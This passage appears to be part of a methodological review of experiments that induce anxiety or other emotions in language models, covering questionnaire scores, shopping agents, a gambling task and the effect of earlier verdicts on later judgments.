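| Natural disaster | 71.4 | 41 | 31 | 40 | 53 | 53 | 43.6 | 68% |
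| Military | 77.2 | 56 | 45 | 67 | 70 | 70 | 61.6 | 34% |
| Average | 67.8 | 41.4 | 35.6 | 43.4 | 52.0 | 54.0 | 45.3 | 61% |

After every story, GPT-4's score was at least double its baseline. The rise is far larger than the variation between runs, so the stories clearly affected its answers.

The averages after relaxation are recalculated from the individual scores because the article's printed averages do not match them. The article gives an average of 47.6 for the Sunset exercise, but the five scores above average 52.0. The printed averages and standard deviations would all fit Sunset scores of 31 (accident), 30 (ambush), 54 (disaster), 53 (attack) and 70 (military), so the article seems to combine two versions of that column. Recalculating raises the overall average after relaxation only slightly, from 44.4 to 45.3, but this is just enough to change the article's own label from "moderate"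 to "high".

To check whether any 300-word text would have the same effect, the experimenters also used a neutral text about two-chamber legislatures. GPT-4 scored lower on the anxiety questionnaire after it than after any of the trauma stories, and the experimenters say the neutral text did not raise its score. They published the neutral scores in an online repository rather than in the article, so the rise from 30.8 to 67.8 is measured against a baseline with no text.

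Unlike the text about legislatures, the trauma stories are about a person, use "I" and tell a sequence of events, as well as being frightening. A first-person account of an uneventful trip to the dentist would be a closer match.

### How much of the rise relaxation removed

Ben-Zion and colleagues report that relaxation lowered the score by about 33%. This divides the fall by the whole score, which makes the exercises look weaker than they were, because nobody can score below 20 and GPT-4 scored 30.8 before it had received any story. The more useful figure is the share of the rise that relaxation removed. With the published averages, this is

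(67.8 − 44.4) / (67.8 − 30.8) = 23.4 / 37.0 = 63%

or 61% with the corrected average. Relaxation therefore removed a little under two-thirds of the rise.

The exercises removed about 70% of the rise after four of the stories but only 34% after the military one, a difference the average doesn't show. After the military story, the Sunset and Winter exercises left GPT-4 at 70, only 7 points below its score with no exercise. Each score after relaxation comes from a single run, and two runs of the same condition can easily differ by 8 points, so small differences between scores mean little. The gap between the military story and the other four is too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

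This is surprising, because the experimenters based the exercises on a mindfulness programme for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. If the exercise's content had to suit the trauma, the Generic version, which is closest to that programme, should have worked well after a military story, but it lowered the score only from 77 to 67.

The exercise labelled "Chat-GPT" worked best, removing 87% of the average rise, compared with 37% for the Winter exercise. The experimenters had prompted GPT to write it as an exercise suitable for chatbots. The text may simply cue the model to answer as a chatbot, which would move its answers back towards its defaults. Testing a plain statement that the model is a chatbot, with no relaxation content, would show how much of the 87% depends on the relaxation.

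### Relief, or a calmer text?

When a relaxation exercise lowers a person's anxiety score, it has presumably calmed them down. GPT-4's score may drop simply because its context now contains 300 frightening words and 300 soothing ones, so its answers fall between those suited to either text alone.

A useful test would be to give the model the exercise with no story before it. The exercise should then do little if it works by relieving an anxious state, but it should still lower the score if the model is following the tone of the text. Ben-Zion and colleagues did not include this condition. If they had, GPT-4's score could have fallen by at most 10.8 points from its baseline of 30.8.

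A larger experiment from 2026 did include it. Wekenborg and colleagues, in *Large language models as experimental systems in human psychopathology*, induced seven states in several models, including anxiety, sadness and anger, then lowered the models' ratings of those states with mindfulness text. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that the mindfulness text also cut the ratings by more than half in models with no induced state. This favours the simpler possibility, at least for those models and rating scales. A relaxation exercise can likewise lower the anxiety of a person who has not just heard a frightening story, and we wouldn't normally call that recovery from trauma.

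Ben-Zion and colleagues also tested whether unrelated text would lower the score, by giving GPT-4 part of a vacuum-cleaner manual instead of a relaxation exercise after a trauma story. The manual lowered the score less than any of the exercises did, and they describe its effect as minimal. A University of Zurich press release presents the manual as the comparison for the trauma stories, but in the article, that comparison was a text about legislatures. Schulz and Scheuber reran the experiment on four other models and found no fall after the manual. So the content of the exercises matters, and pushing the story further back in the context is not enough to produce the fall seen after them.

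### How long the effect lasts

The relaxation result shows that later text in the same context can offset earlier text. How long a story's effect would last if nothing offset it is still unknown, because each questionnaire statement came in its own request, directly after the story. The twentieth answer was therefore no further from the story than the first.

The vacuum-cleaner manual put about 300 unrelated words between the story and the question, which was the closest the experiment came to a delay. Most of the reported anxiety remained, but the story was still in the context, so GPT-4 could use all of it when answering.

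Ben-Zion and colleagues did not measure how long the story's effect lasts within a conversation or test whether it carries over to a new one. To measure how long it lasts, an experimenter could put 300, 3,000 and 30,000 neutral words after the story and plot the scores. To test whether it carries over, they would have to open a new conversation without the story. Schulz and Scheuber classify the reported anxiety as an "in-context" state, meaning it disappears in a new conversation.

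They compare this with amphetamine psychosis, which is real while it lasts but goes away within days of stopping the drug. The short life of an in-context state is therefore no reason to deny that it exists. But they argue that a treatment can be said to have lasting effects only if the state it treats lasts. If removing the story fully restores the original answers, a relaxation exercise has nothing to treat after the conversation ends.

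### Whose anxiety does the questionnaire measure?

The stories and the STAI statements are both written in the first person. When GPT-4 receives an account of an ambush followed by "I am tense", it could take the statement as the narrator's next line. "Very much so" would then be the correct answer to a question about the story. Onysk and Huys relied on this kind of inference when they had a model work out people's moods from their written accounts.

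The system instruction told GPT-4 to answer about its "current state", which should make it less likely that GPT-4 answered for the narrator, but a model can easily apply that phrase to the narrator too. Rewriting the ambush as something that happened to a man called Peter would help to test this. If GPT-4 was answering for the narrator, its score should drop sharply, because "I" would no longer refer to the person in the ambush. If frightening content raises the score in some other way, most of the increase should remain.

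Ben-Zion and colleagues state that they use "state anxiety" metaphorically, for GPT-4's answers on scales designed for people, and that language models cannot experience emotions in a human way. They are less careful in their discussion, where they describe GPT-4 as "negatively affected by emotional text" and suggest adding relaxation texts to conversations to manage its "state anxiety" and the associated biases.

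That suggestion goes beyond the experiment, which did not measure bias. It is based on the earlier anxiety inductions, which did not show that a higher questionnaire score caused the extra stereotyped answers, so lowering the score may not change those answers. The obvious next experiment is to ask the stereotype questions after a story alone and after a story followed by an exercise.

### Predicting the scores from the texts

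Schulz and Scheuber tried to find out whether the result needs any explanation beyond what the model has learned from human writing. That writing includes questionnaires, descriptions of trauma and accounts of how people feel after relaxing. A model could use these texts to predict which answers usually follow an ambush, without anything like anxiety being involved.

In their test, they showed the texts to language models that were not part of the original experiment, told them what the experimenters would measure, and asked them to predict the scores separately for a healthy adult who had read the texts and for a model that had received them. The forecasting models had to come from a different developer, because a copy of GPT-4 might match GPT-4's scores simply by being the same model.

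When asked what a person would score, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B correctly predicted the direction and approximate size of both the rise after trauma narratives and the fall after relaxation. Schulz and Scheuber conclude that the experiment cannot distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of the text, since both lead to the same scores.

This is a good argument against treating the questionnaire as evidence of a mood, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 has nothing like one. If a model did have a state that worked like human anxiety, people who know about anxiety could predict its scores too. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge this, and also that their rule may reject some true matches between machine and human processes.

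The forecasters may have learned from the GPT-4 study in training, even though they all answered that they did not know it, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recall it. They also predicted only the overall rise and fall, not the scores in each condition, so the forecasts do not account for details such as the scores that stayed high after the military story.

Ben-Zion and colleagues tested only one model, but Schulz and Scheuber's reruns found that anxiety scores rose after the trauma narratives and fell after relaxation in all four models tested, the three forecasters and GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score repeatedly fell further after relaxation than any forecaster had predicted. Schulz and Scheuber do not count this as evidence of a state either, and suggest looking inside the model to find the cause.

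### From the questionnaire to negative sentences

To test for an interpretation bias, which an anxiety score doesn't measure, the experimenters would have needed to follow the stories with an ambiguous scenario like the one about the tired boss, and compare the readings with those after a neutral story. GPT-4 might have more often expected to be fired after the accident story. It might also have answered that the boss had slept badly, while still scoring 61.6 on the questionnaire.

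Wekenborg and colleagues came closer to testing this. According to TU Dresden (2026), the models tended to complete sentences more negatively after sadness induction. An unfinished sentence can be ambiguous because it may allow either a pleasant or an unpleasant ending.

But the evidence is limited. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions*, an outside expert notes that the researchers measured this bias in only one model, and that five repetitions are too few for some of the percentages they report. The researchers also used GPT-4 to help write the prompts they later tested it with.

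Even with more repetitions, sentence completion makes it hard to separate interpretation from word association, because many sad words can complete a sentence such as "My future will be". Foils would help here as well. These would be gloomy endings that do not fit the sentence.

### Grocery shopping after traumatic stories

In *Inducing State Anxiety in LLM Agents Reproduces Human-Like Biases in Consumer Decision-Making* (2025), Ben-Zion and his team moved from studying models' self-reports to studying their actions. They had ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fill a grocery basket on a budget of $24, $54 or $108, before and after reading a traumatic story. Stress and anxiety are known to affect what people buy.

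Across 2,250 runs, every model chose less nutritious baskets after the stories, at every budget. The basket health score, which rates nutritional quality, fell by between 0.081 and 0.126. The size of the effect, measured by Cohen's d (the average change divided by the standard deviation), was between 1.07 and 2.05. All p-values were below 0.001 after correction for multiple tests.

These effects are very large by the standards of psychology, where a d of 0.8 already counts as large. But d measures a change relative to how much the scores vary. The two ranges imply a standard deviation between about 0.04 and 0.12, so a change of around 0.1 is enough to produce a large d. Repeated runs of one model with the same budget probably vary much less than different shoppers do. A d of 2 therefore means that the story changed the basket reliably, not that it affected the agent twice as much as a d of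 1 would affect a person.

The shopping result is still more informative than a questionnaire score. The shopping task includes no questions about feeling tense, so the model cannot lower the health score just by matching "I am tense" to a frightening story. Something about the story changed the model's choices on an apparently unrelated task. However, Ho and colleagues found no significant average effect of induced emotion on gambling choices, so such carry-over does not appear on every task.

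### Mood, or a different shopping list?

A model might choose a less healthy basket because of something like anxiety, the particular events in the story, or simply the extra text. The reported effects are differences between baskets chosen before and after a traumatic story, so they could reflect any or all of these.

Someone who has just been through a natural disaster might sensibly buy tinned soup, crackers and other food that keeps without a fridge. This basket could well get a lower nutrition score because it has fewer fresh vegetables, even though an emergency planner would recommend it. After an accident, a shopper with a broken arm might prefer ready meals to anything that needs chopping. A model that chose these foods would be using the story as information about the customer.

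Adding text could change what the agent buys even if the text isn't emotional. If the instructions ask for a balanced basket, 300 words about anything else may weaken their influence, and the agent may shift towards popular products. Shopping agents are sensitive to non-emotional context. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that changes to prices, ratings and psychological nudges in a realistic web shop shifted agents' choices substantially and predictably.

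Doing the task twice can also affect the results. If the first basket was still in the context when the agent filled the second, the agent may have chosen different items just for variety. If the first basket was healthy, the second had more room to be worse than to be better. Separate runs with and without a story would avoid this, as would a comparison group that shopped twice with a neutral story in between.

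The explanations make different predictions once the stories include some that are not traumatic:

| Story before shopping | If any extra text lowers the score | If an anxious mood lowers it | If the agent shops for the events in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day of errands | Less healthy | No change | Little change |
| Car accident | Less healthy | Less healthy | More food that needs no preparation |
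| Natural disaster | Less healthy | Less healthy | More tinned and dried food |
| A child's birthday party | Less healthy | No change, or healthier | More cake and fizzy drinks |

The birthday party row is the most useful because, if that text lowered the health score as much as the car accident text did, an unpleasant mood could not be the general explanation. The text about ordinary errands is the neutral control.

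Knowing which products were chosen would help as much as the health score in judging whether the effect resembles a mood. Anxious people often eat sweets and snacks for comfort, so a mood-like effect should put more of these in the basket after every traumatic story. If the disaster story led to tinned beans and the accident story to frozen pizza, the same drop in the health score would have two different causes, neither of which requires a mood.

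Relaxation exercises could also help test whether the same state caused both the questionnaire answers and the unhealthy baskets. In GPT-4, the exercise written for chatbots removed much more of the rise in reported anxiety than the winter scene did. If one state caused both effects, the chatbot exercise should also restore more of the lost nutrition. But mindfulness and healthy eating often appear together in human writing, so an exercise about breathing might lead the agent to choose healthier food by association. The experimenter would therefore also have to give the agent each exercise with no story before it, as with the questionnaire.

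Even if something like anxiety caused the shift, buying crisps would not show a negative interpretation, because the agent has nothing ambiguous to interpret. To test interpretation bias, the shopping task would need to include an ambiguous fact, such as a notice that deliveries "may change next week". An agent that bought twelve tins of tomatoes because it took this to mean shortages would have interpreted the notice negatively, and the experimenter could count how often this happened after each story.

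## Imagined emotional scenes before a gambling task

Ho and colleagues tested whether emotional text affects models' choices in a longer task than the shopping agents had. They had four small language models imagine an emotional scene and then play the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game that psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. Each model made 100 choices and was told after each one how much it had won or lost.

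On average, the scenes did not reliably change how well the models played. But in the human study that Ho and colleagues followed, happy people played better than sad people early in the game. The experiment on models was too small to rule out an effect that large, and anger may have changed how some models played at the start.

### Four decks of cards

In each round, the player takes a card from one of four decks. Every card wins money, and some also carry a penalty. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* lists the payoffs:

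| Deck | Win per card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Total after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B lose money in the long run, but the player has to find this out. Deck B looks excellent for eight cards, and then the ninth costs $1,250. That loss is ambiguous, since it could mean that B is a bad deck or that the player was unlucky. The player never has to say how they interpret it, so an experimenter sees only which deck they choose next.

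The usual measure is the net score, calculated separately for each block of 20 cards:

net score = cards from C and D − cards from A and B

It runs from −20 to 20, and swapping one bad card for a good one raises it by 2.

The score does not change when a participant switches between C and D, which is a problem because mood may cause such a switch. In *Unhappiness Intensifies the Avoidance of Frequent Losses While Happiness Overcomes It*, some participants overheard a rude customer complaining, and the others heard the same conversation without the emotion. The annoyed listeners tended to avoid C, the good deck with frequent losses. Buelow, Okdie and Blaine (2013) found roughly the opposite effect in *Seeing the forest through the trees*, where students in a negative mood chose C more often in the final rounds than those in a positive mood.

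A low score is also hard to interpret. In *Reexamining the Validity and Reliability of the Clinical Version* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2013), 72 healthy people played a version of the game and chose deck B more often than deck C in their first 100 cards. They seem to have preferred rare losses to frequent ones, even if that meant losing money overall.

No single pattern of play indicates a negative emotion, either. *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking* reports the result in its title for gambles framed as gains, although both emotions are unpleasant.

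### Happy and sad card players

De Vries, Holland and Witteman (2008, *In the winning mood*) showed 52 students a short clip from either *The Muppet Show* or *Schindler's List* before the game. In cards 21 to 40, the Muppet group averaged a net score of 6.17 and the sad group 1.43, a difference of between two and three cards. The two groups did not differ significantly in any other block. In a computerised repeat with 32 students, the averages for the same block were 3.55 and −1.71, but the sad group did better in the last 20 cards.

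By about card 20, players often have a hunch about which decks are good but cannot yet explain it. De Vries and colleagues suggest that happy people trust such hunches more. On this account, the sad students did worse because they relied less on their hunches, not because they interpreted their losses more negatively. The study had no neutral group, so the happy clip could have improved performance, the sad clip could have worsened it, or both.

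### Writing and rating the scenes

The scenes were about 100 words each and did not name the emotion. In one angry scene, a friend loses their job to someone who has contributed nothing, while the team watches in silence. Each scene appeared just before the rules of the game, as the model's answer to "How are you feeling right now?"

As a manipulation check, a separately prompted model rated each scene's valence V from −1 to 1 and its arousal A from 0 to 1. The experimenters used these ratings to calculate how far each emotion was from a midpoint:

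distance = √[V² + (A − 0.5)²]

They also repeated the calculation with arousal on a scale from −1 to 1, which makes differences in arousal count double.

| Emotion | Distance from the midpoint | Distance with arousal counted double |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.849 | 0.910 |
| Anger | 0.761 | 1.009 |
| Anxiety | 0.724 | 0.982 |
| Sadness | 0.516 | 0.535 |

Sadness was the weakest induction on both scales. Counting arousal double hardly changes its distance, so nearly all of that distance comes from unpleasantness. Solving the two equations for each emotion gives a valence of about −0.5 for sadness, −0.6 for anxiety and −0.7 for anger. The sad scenes were therefore almost as unpleasant as the anxious ones and differed mainly in being calmer.

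The midpoint is also a poor stand-in for neutral text. The rating instructions gave a purely factual description as an example of zero valence and 0.1 arousal, which is 0.4 from the midpoint. By this measure, factual text would be nearly as emotional as a sad scene.

People recognised the emotions easily. Three readers sorted 80 scenes into the four categories and got 73, 76 and 79 right. But the readers and the rating model judged only the text, and the model was even told to ignore its own emotion. Their judgments show that the scenes were emotional, but not that the scenes affected the models that played the game.

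The experimenters also used the ratings to choose which models would do the gambling task. They excluded Gemma3-4B and Phi-4-Mini, whose angry and sad scenes received the same ratings for valence and arousal. Oddly, a model asked to name the emotion instead identified it correctly in every one of Gemma's scenes. The four remaining models were OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

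### Three agent designs

Each model played as three kinds of agent, which differ in how they keep track of the game:

- A Query agent receives a list of its past choices and their results, and simply picks the next deck.
- A ReAct agent writes a short piece of reasoning before each choice, and this reasoning stays in its context.
- A Reflexion agent regularly condenses its experience into a short note on strategy and reads that note before choosing.

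Without an emotional scene, the Reflexion agent running on GPT-oss-20b learned at the pace closest to people's. Some of the other agents hardly learned at all. In every game without a scene, the ReAct agent running on Qwen2.5-7B had a net score of exactly zero in each of the first two blocks and a profit of zero after 40 rounds. Drawing ten cards from each deck gives this result (−250 − 250 + 250 + 250 = 0), so the agent probably went through the decks in turn. Its play varied so little that even a tiny effect of anger would have been easy to detect, but an agent that ignores its winnings can't be used to test how emotion affects learning from them.

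### The average effect

Ho and colleagues found no stable average effect of happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety on the net score. But the detailed tests in their appendix compare only angry scenes with no scene. The human study compared happy and sad people, so these tests do not directly check whether the human result holds in language models.

The table shows the Reflexion agents' average net scores in rounds 21 to 40, the stage when mood affected the students. The last column gives the smallest difference the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting, calculated from the published differences and p-values for 18 matched pairs of games.

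| Model | No scene | Angry scene | p | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 12.2 | 9.7 | 0.37 | About 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.59 | About 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0.53 | About 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.92 | About 16 |

The happy and sad students differed by about 5 points. An effect of that size would probably have gone undetected in all four Reflexion agents, including the one that learned most like a person. Ho and colleagues report lower detection thresholds, between 6 and 8 for Reflexion, but their figures match the results for rounds 1 to 20, where neither they nor de Vries and colleagues expected much of an effect. The Query and ReAct agents varied less, so an effect of about 5 points could have been detected in several of them.

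The appendix contains 48 tests of anger, covering four models, three agent designs and four measures of play. Two have p-values below 0.05, both for the ReAct agent running on Qwen3-4B, which scored lower in the first block and made less profit. If anger had no effect, we would still expect about 2.4 such results. The experimenters report no correction for the number of tests, and neither result would remain significant after one.

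Average profit was lower after the angry scene in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and agent, including all nine that used the three smaller models. If the scene made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence, because profit is only one of the four measures and the combinations may not be fully independent, but it suggests that the non-significant results could include a small harmful effect. Since the comparison games had no scene, any such effect could come from the additional 100 words instead of the anger.

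### Anger in the first rounds

After finding no general pattern, the experimenters looked more closely at anger, partly because its scenes were rated so consistently. They measured early exploration by counting how many different decks an agent tried in its first ten rounds.

Among the Query agents, anger reduced exploration in Qwen3-4B (d = −0.85) and Qwen2.5-7B (d = −0.87) but increased it in GPT-oss-20b (d = 0.33) and Llama-3.1-8B (d = 0.56). With 18 games per condition, the two reductions have p-values between 0.01 and 0.02, which would not be significant after correcting for the 12 combinations tested. The two increases are smaller and could easily be due to chance.

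They also recorded the round in which an agent first began choosing the same deck three times in a row, which they called lock-in. For the Query agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, lock-in came about 11 rounds earlier after an angry scene (d = −1.29, p = 0.0003). This is the strongest result in the experiment, and it would remain significant after correction for more than 100 comparisons. In GPT-oss-20b, however, an angry scene delayed lock-in (d = 0.85).

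"Lock-in" is a strong term for three identical choices in a row. An agent choosing at random would begin such a run at around round 19 on average, and the definition doesn't require it to stay with the deck afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B started repeating choices sooner, but it may not have committed to a strategy. Its net score in the second block was also about 6 points lower after anger, though this difference was not significant (p = 0.11).

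Anger also appeared to slow recovery from a bad start. When a Reflexion agent running on GPT-oss-20b had chosen mostly bad decks in the first 20 rounds, it improved less in the next 20 after an angry scene than after no scene. The difference was significant only in this model. The experimenters made this comparison after finding no effect in the averages, and splitting 18 games per condition into good and bad starts leaves few games in each group.

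To explain the poorer recovery, they fitted a formula to the agents' choices:

probability of choosing a deck ∝ exp(β × μ + γ / √(n + 1))

Here μ is the deck's average result so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried it. An agent with a high β follows the results it has seen closely. An agent with a high γ favours decks it has rarely tried, because the second term falls from γ for an untried deck to γ/2 after three cards and γ/3 after eight.

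After anger, this agent's β was lower at around rounds 21 to 30, so its choices followed its results less closely. Ho and colleagues describe this as reduced sensitivity to penalties, but μ combines wins and penalties, so a lower β could equally reflect reduced sensitivity to wins. They also found signs of a higher γ between rounds 20 and 40, which would mean a stronger preference for rarely tried decks. The Qwen models instead explored less after anger, so anger did not reduce exploration in all of these agents. GPT-3.5 also explored more in its simpler slot-machine game, but after anxious text.

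### Why was the average effect so small?

A weak induction could explain a null result for sadness, but is a less convincing explanation for anger. Readers easily recognised the angry scenes, which were far from the midpoint in both valence and arousal. The connection between the scene and the game may instead have been weak. A friend's unfair dismissal gives an agent no reason to prefer one treasure chest (the prompt's term for a deck) to another, whereas a disaster story could affect which groceries it buys.

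Existing evidence suggests that larger models would not have shown a larger effect. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave the Iowa Gambling Task to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models, and all five outscored 120 people. GPT-4o's pattern of choices stayed much the same across 19 variations, including instructions to play a risk-taking or risk-averse character. If an explicit instruction to take risks hardly changed its choices, an imagined scene probably wouldn't either.

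Greater ability does not always protect a model from emotional influence, though. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Hulk-like GPT* (2024), induced emotions mostly did not affect GPT-4's play in bargaining and other games, but anger could still disrupt it. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning can make a model more vulnerable to emotional steering, because the model generates justifications for the emotion it was given.

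Feedback from the game may also have outweighed the scene. By round 40, a Query agent's context contains 39 results directly relevant to the next choice and one unrelated story. The rules also push every agent toward the same choices by telling it to stay away from the bad chests. Bull, Tippett and Addis (2015), in *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task*, note that this hint is critical to good performance in people.

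If feedback outweighs the scene, the scene should have its largest effect on the first choice, when there are no results yet. But the first choice is also the least informative, because the models strongly favoured certain letters in the first round. Ho and colleagues shuffled the decks so that a favourite letter would not always lead to the same deck. This protects the net score from the letter preference, but the letter can still determine the first choice.

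### Early effects and late effects

The students' film clip ended before the game began, so their mood could fade over the roughly 20 minutes of play. The models' scene stayed in the context for all 100 rounds. If anger affects the models only in early rounds, we cannot conclude that its effect wore off, because feedback accumulated over the same rounds.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by introducing the same scene before round 1 in some games and before round 61 in others. If feedback weakens the effect, the scene should have little influence when introduced before round 61. If distance from the scene matters more, it should have about as much influence then as before round 1.

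Deleting the scene after round 20 would instead test whether it can affect later choices indirectly. An agent that repeated one deck early on has learned less about the others, and a Reflexion agent has also written strategy notes while the scene was in its context. The history and notes would remain after the deletion, so the scene could still affect round 60 through the earlier choices it caused, even with no emotional text left in the context.

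## What unemotional text does to later judgments

In the gambling game, the growing record of wins and losses may have affected the model more than the imagined scene did. Any experiment that asks several questions in one conversation creates a similar record of the model's earlier answers. If a series of unemotional verdicts changes how a model judges the next uncertain case, some effects of anxious or sad text may not need an emotional explanation.

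Sid-Ali Temkit (2026) tested this on twelve models and released the code and data online as chutapp's *AMEL* ("accumulated message effects on LLM judgments").

### Judging code, comments and meals

The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a piece of code was ready for production, a comment was appropriate, or a meal was a healthy choice. Most models judged each of the 63 test items ten times with no history. They then judged the same items after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier turns, each containing another item and its verdict. These earlier verdicts were 90% "no" in one condition, 90% "yes" in another, and evenly split in a third.

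The earlier items were about the same subject as the test item, and their verdicts were correct. When the subject was code and most of the earlier verdicts were "no", nearly all the earlier programs were therefore bad and were correctly rejected.

The histories changed the answers by about five percentage points on average (d = −0.17). This effect is small, but it was significant in ten of the twelve models after correction for multiple tests. Larger models generally changed less, with an effect of 0.34 in GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.17 in GPT-5.2. Google's models were an exception, as the effect was larger in Gemini Pro than in the smaller Flash.

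The effect also depended on how uncertain the model was to begin with. Temkit measured this by entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of "yes" answers with no history. H is 0 if all ten answers agree and 1 if they split five to five. d was −0.36 for the most uncertain items, where at least three of ten answers usually differed from the rest, and −0.15 for items the model had answered the same way every time. In the first version of the results, which covered eleven models, these two groups changed by 12.7 and 4.1 points.

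Unemotional verdicts about code and lunch affect later judgments of ambiguous items more than those of clear ones. When an emotional induction produces the same pattern, it looks like an interpretation bias, but it is weak evidence of anything like a mood.

Temkit's labels did not reliably identify which items the model was uncertain about. In 79% of the cases labelled ambiguous, the model gave the same answer all ten times when it had no history. The scenarios in mood experiments may have this problem too. An unexpected text message late at night may look ambiguous to an experimenter even if a model interprets it the same way every time.

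### Which way did the answers move?

Temkit's summary is that models shift towards the answer that prevails in the conversation. The published scores make this doubtful. Each score is a difference between two probabilities:

bias score = P(prevailing answer | history) − P(prevailing answer | no history)

A positive score means that the model conformed to the history, but the average score is negative, so by the formula the models moved away from the prevailing answer. The table shows what each interpretation implies, using the averages from the first version.

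| Earlier verdicts | Published score | Change in "yes" answers, by the formula | Change in "yes" answers, by the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.107 | Up 10.7 points | Down 10.7 points |
| Evenly split | −0.097 | Unclear, because neither answer prevails | Down 9.7 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.049 | Up 4.9 points | Up 4.9 points |

The examples support the formula. With no history, GPT-4.1 Nano always judged a comment beginning "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard" to be inappropriate. After ten turns of mostly "no", it accepted the comment every time. Temkit gives this change a score of −1, which is correct only if the score is based on the probability of "no".

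The probabilities that GPT-4.1 Nano assigned to its first word are consistent with this. When it judged code with no history, its average probability of "yes" was 13%, and both kinds of one-sided history raised that probability. In a separate check at lower temperatures, the model's average score on code after mostly-"no" histories was −0.28. "Yes" could hardly have fallen by 28 points from such a low start, so "no" must have fallen instead.

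An early summary in the chutapp repository describes the result as "assimilation, not contrast", meaning that judgments moved towards the history. The evidence above suggests that they moved away from mostly-"no" histories, at least in GPT-4.1 Nano. Temkit calls only one model contrarian, Qwen3-4B, but its average score is positive, which by the formula makes it one of the few that conformed. Recounting the "yes" answers in the public data would settle which way the judgments moved.

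This could be a contrast effect, in which a mediocre program looks good after nine rejected ones. A simpler possibility is that a model that always rejects an item can only change its answer to "yes", so anything that disturbs its answers will make it look more generous.

If stories work the same way, a horrifying one could make an ambiguous event seem milder. Someone who has just described an ambush may not find a tired boss very threatening. An experiment could then show no negative shift even though the story affected the model's judgment.

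### Negative and balanced histories

Mostly-"no" histories changed the answers 1.52 times as much as mostly-"yes" histories. This ratio compares the sizes of the changes on the same items and ignores their direction, so it does not show that negative histories made judgments more negative. It does show that unemotional text can have a larger effect in its negative version than in its positive one. A sad story that changes more answers than a happy story is therefore not necessarily producing a mood.

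The ratio could come from the word "no" itself or from the idea of rejection. To separate these explanations, Temkit asked two small models whether code should be rejected, so that "no" meant approval. Mostly-"no" histories still had the larger effect in GPT-4.1 Nano, although the ratio fell from 1.41 to 1.12. In Llama 3.2 3B, it fell from 1.11 to 0.98. With only 21 items per model, none of these differences between negative and positive histories was significant, so the test does not show which explanation is right.

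The evenly split history is closest to a neutral-text control, and it had almost as large an effect as the mostly-"no" history. Temkit interprets this as a shift towards "no", perhaps because a series of evaluations makes the model more critical. This interpretation has the same sign problem as the main result. If the two scores track the same answer, the effect of the mostly-"no" history was only about one point larger than that of the evenly split one. Most of the change would then come from having any history, much as neutral passages raised the number of biased answers in the stereotype experiment.

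But the balanced history still consisted of verdicts. Temkit did not test ordinary prose, so the result does not show whether 300 words about legislatures would affect judgments of code or meals.

### Length and position

Histories of 50 turns had about the same effect as histories of 5. The fitted change was 0.005 points per extra turn, or about 0.2 points over 45 turns, and was not significant. A few verdicts about code were enough to produce the effect, so an effect that appears at once and remains for many turns does not necessarily indicate a lasting mood.

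Temkit also placed five "no" turns at the start, at the end or throughout a conversation of 50 turns, with the other 45 turns evenly split. The average scores on code were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, which are statistically indistinguishable. Temkit concludes that five one-sided turns are enough to change answers wherever they appear. However, the test covered only two small models and did not compare these conversations with ones of 50 balanced turns. Since balanced histories also change answers, the five "no" turns may have added little to the effect.

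*Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, by Wu and Griffiths, found that the order of evidence does bias models' judgments in other tasks, and that newer models show this more strongly than their predecessors. That evidence is relevant to the judgment, whereas the verdict on one program is irrelevant to the next. A trauma story may be more like the evidence if the model treats it as information about the person asking, and more like the earlier verdict if it doesn't.

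The length result may also not apply to text that argues for something. According to AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Grok-4 changed its stance on more than a quarter of political questions after 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy. That text gives reasons for particular political answers, whereas a fiftieth rejected program adds little beyond what was already there by the fifth.

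Even a few words of unemotional context, such as a writer's name or nationality, can change how a model evaluates the same text. The University of Zurich reports that Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale had four models make a total of 192,000 assessments of texts on controversial topics. The models gave biased judgments only when they were told who had written the text.

### How large is the effect of earlier verdicts?

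The 84,088 answers behind the five-point average cover only 63 items, and answers to the same item are not independent, so the average is less certain than it would be with that many independent answers. After accounting for this, the 95% confidence interval for d is −0.21 to −0.13, which still excludes zero.

Missing answers are a larger concern. The automatic scorer could not classify about 7% of the replies as "yes" or "no", often because the model had answered that it depended. This happened more often with no history (9.7%) than with a history (6.3% to 7.4%). The effect would shrink to d = −0.025 if every unclassified answer had gone against it, and grow to d = −0.32 if every one had gone in its favour. Neither extreme is likely, but the size of the effect depends partly on how these replies are counted, and they may have been the most sensible responses to ambiguous items.

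Temkit is also the experiment's only author and assigned the original item labels alone. Five outside raters later judged the same items, and the entropy analysis does not use the labels, so the finding of a larger effect on uncertain items does not depend on one person's opinion. Independent checking would help most with the direction of the effect.

### Rating a feeling alone or beside others

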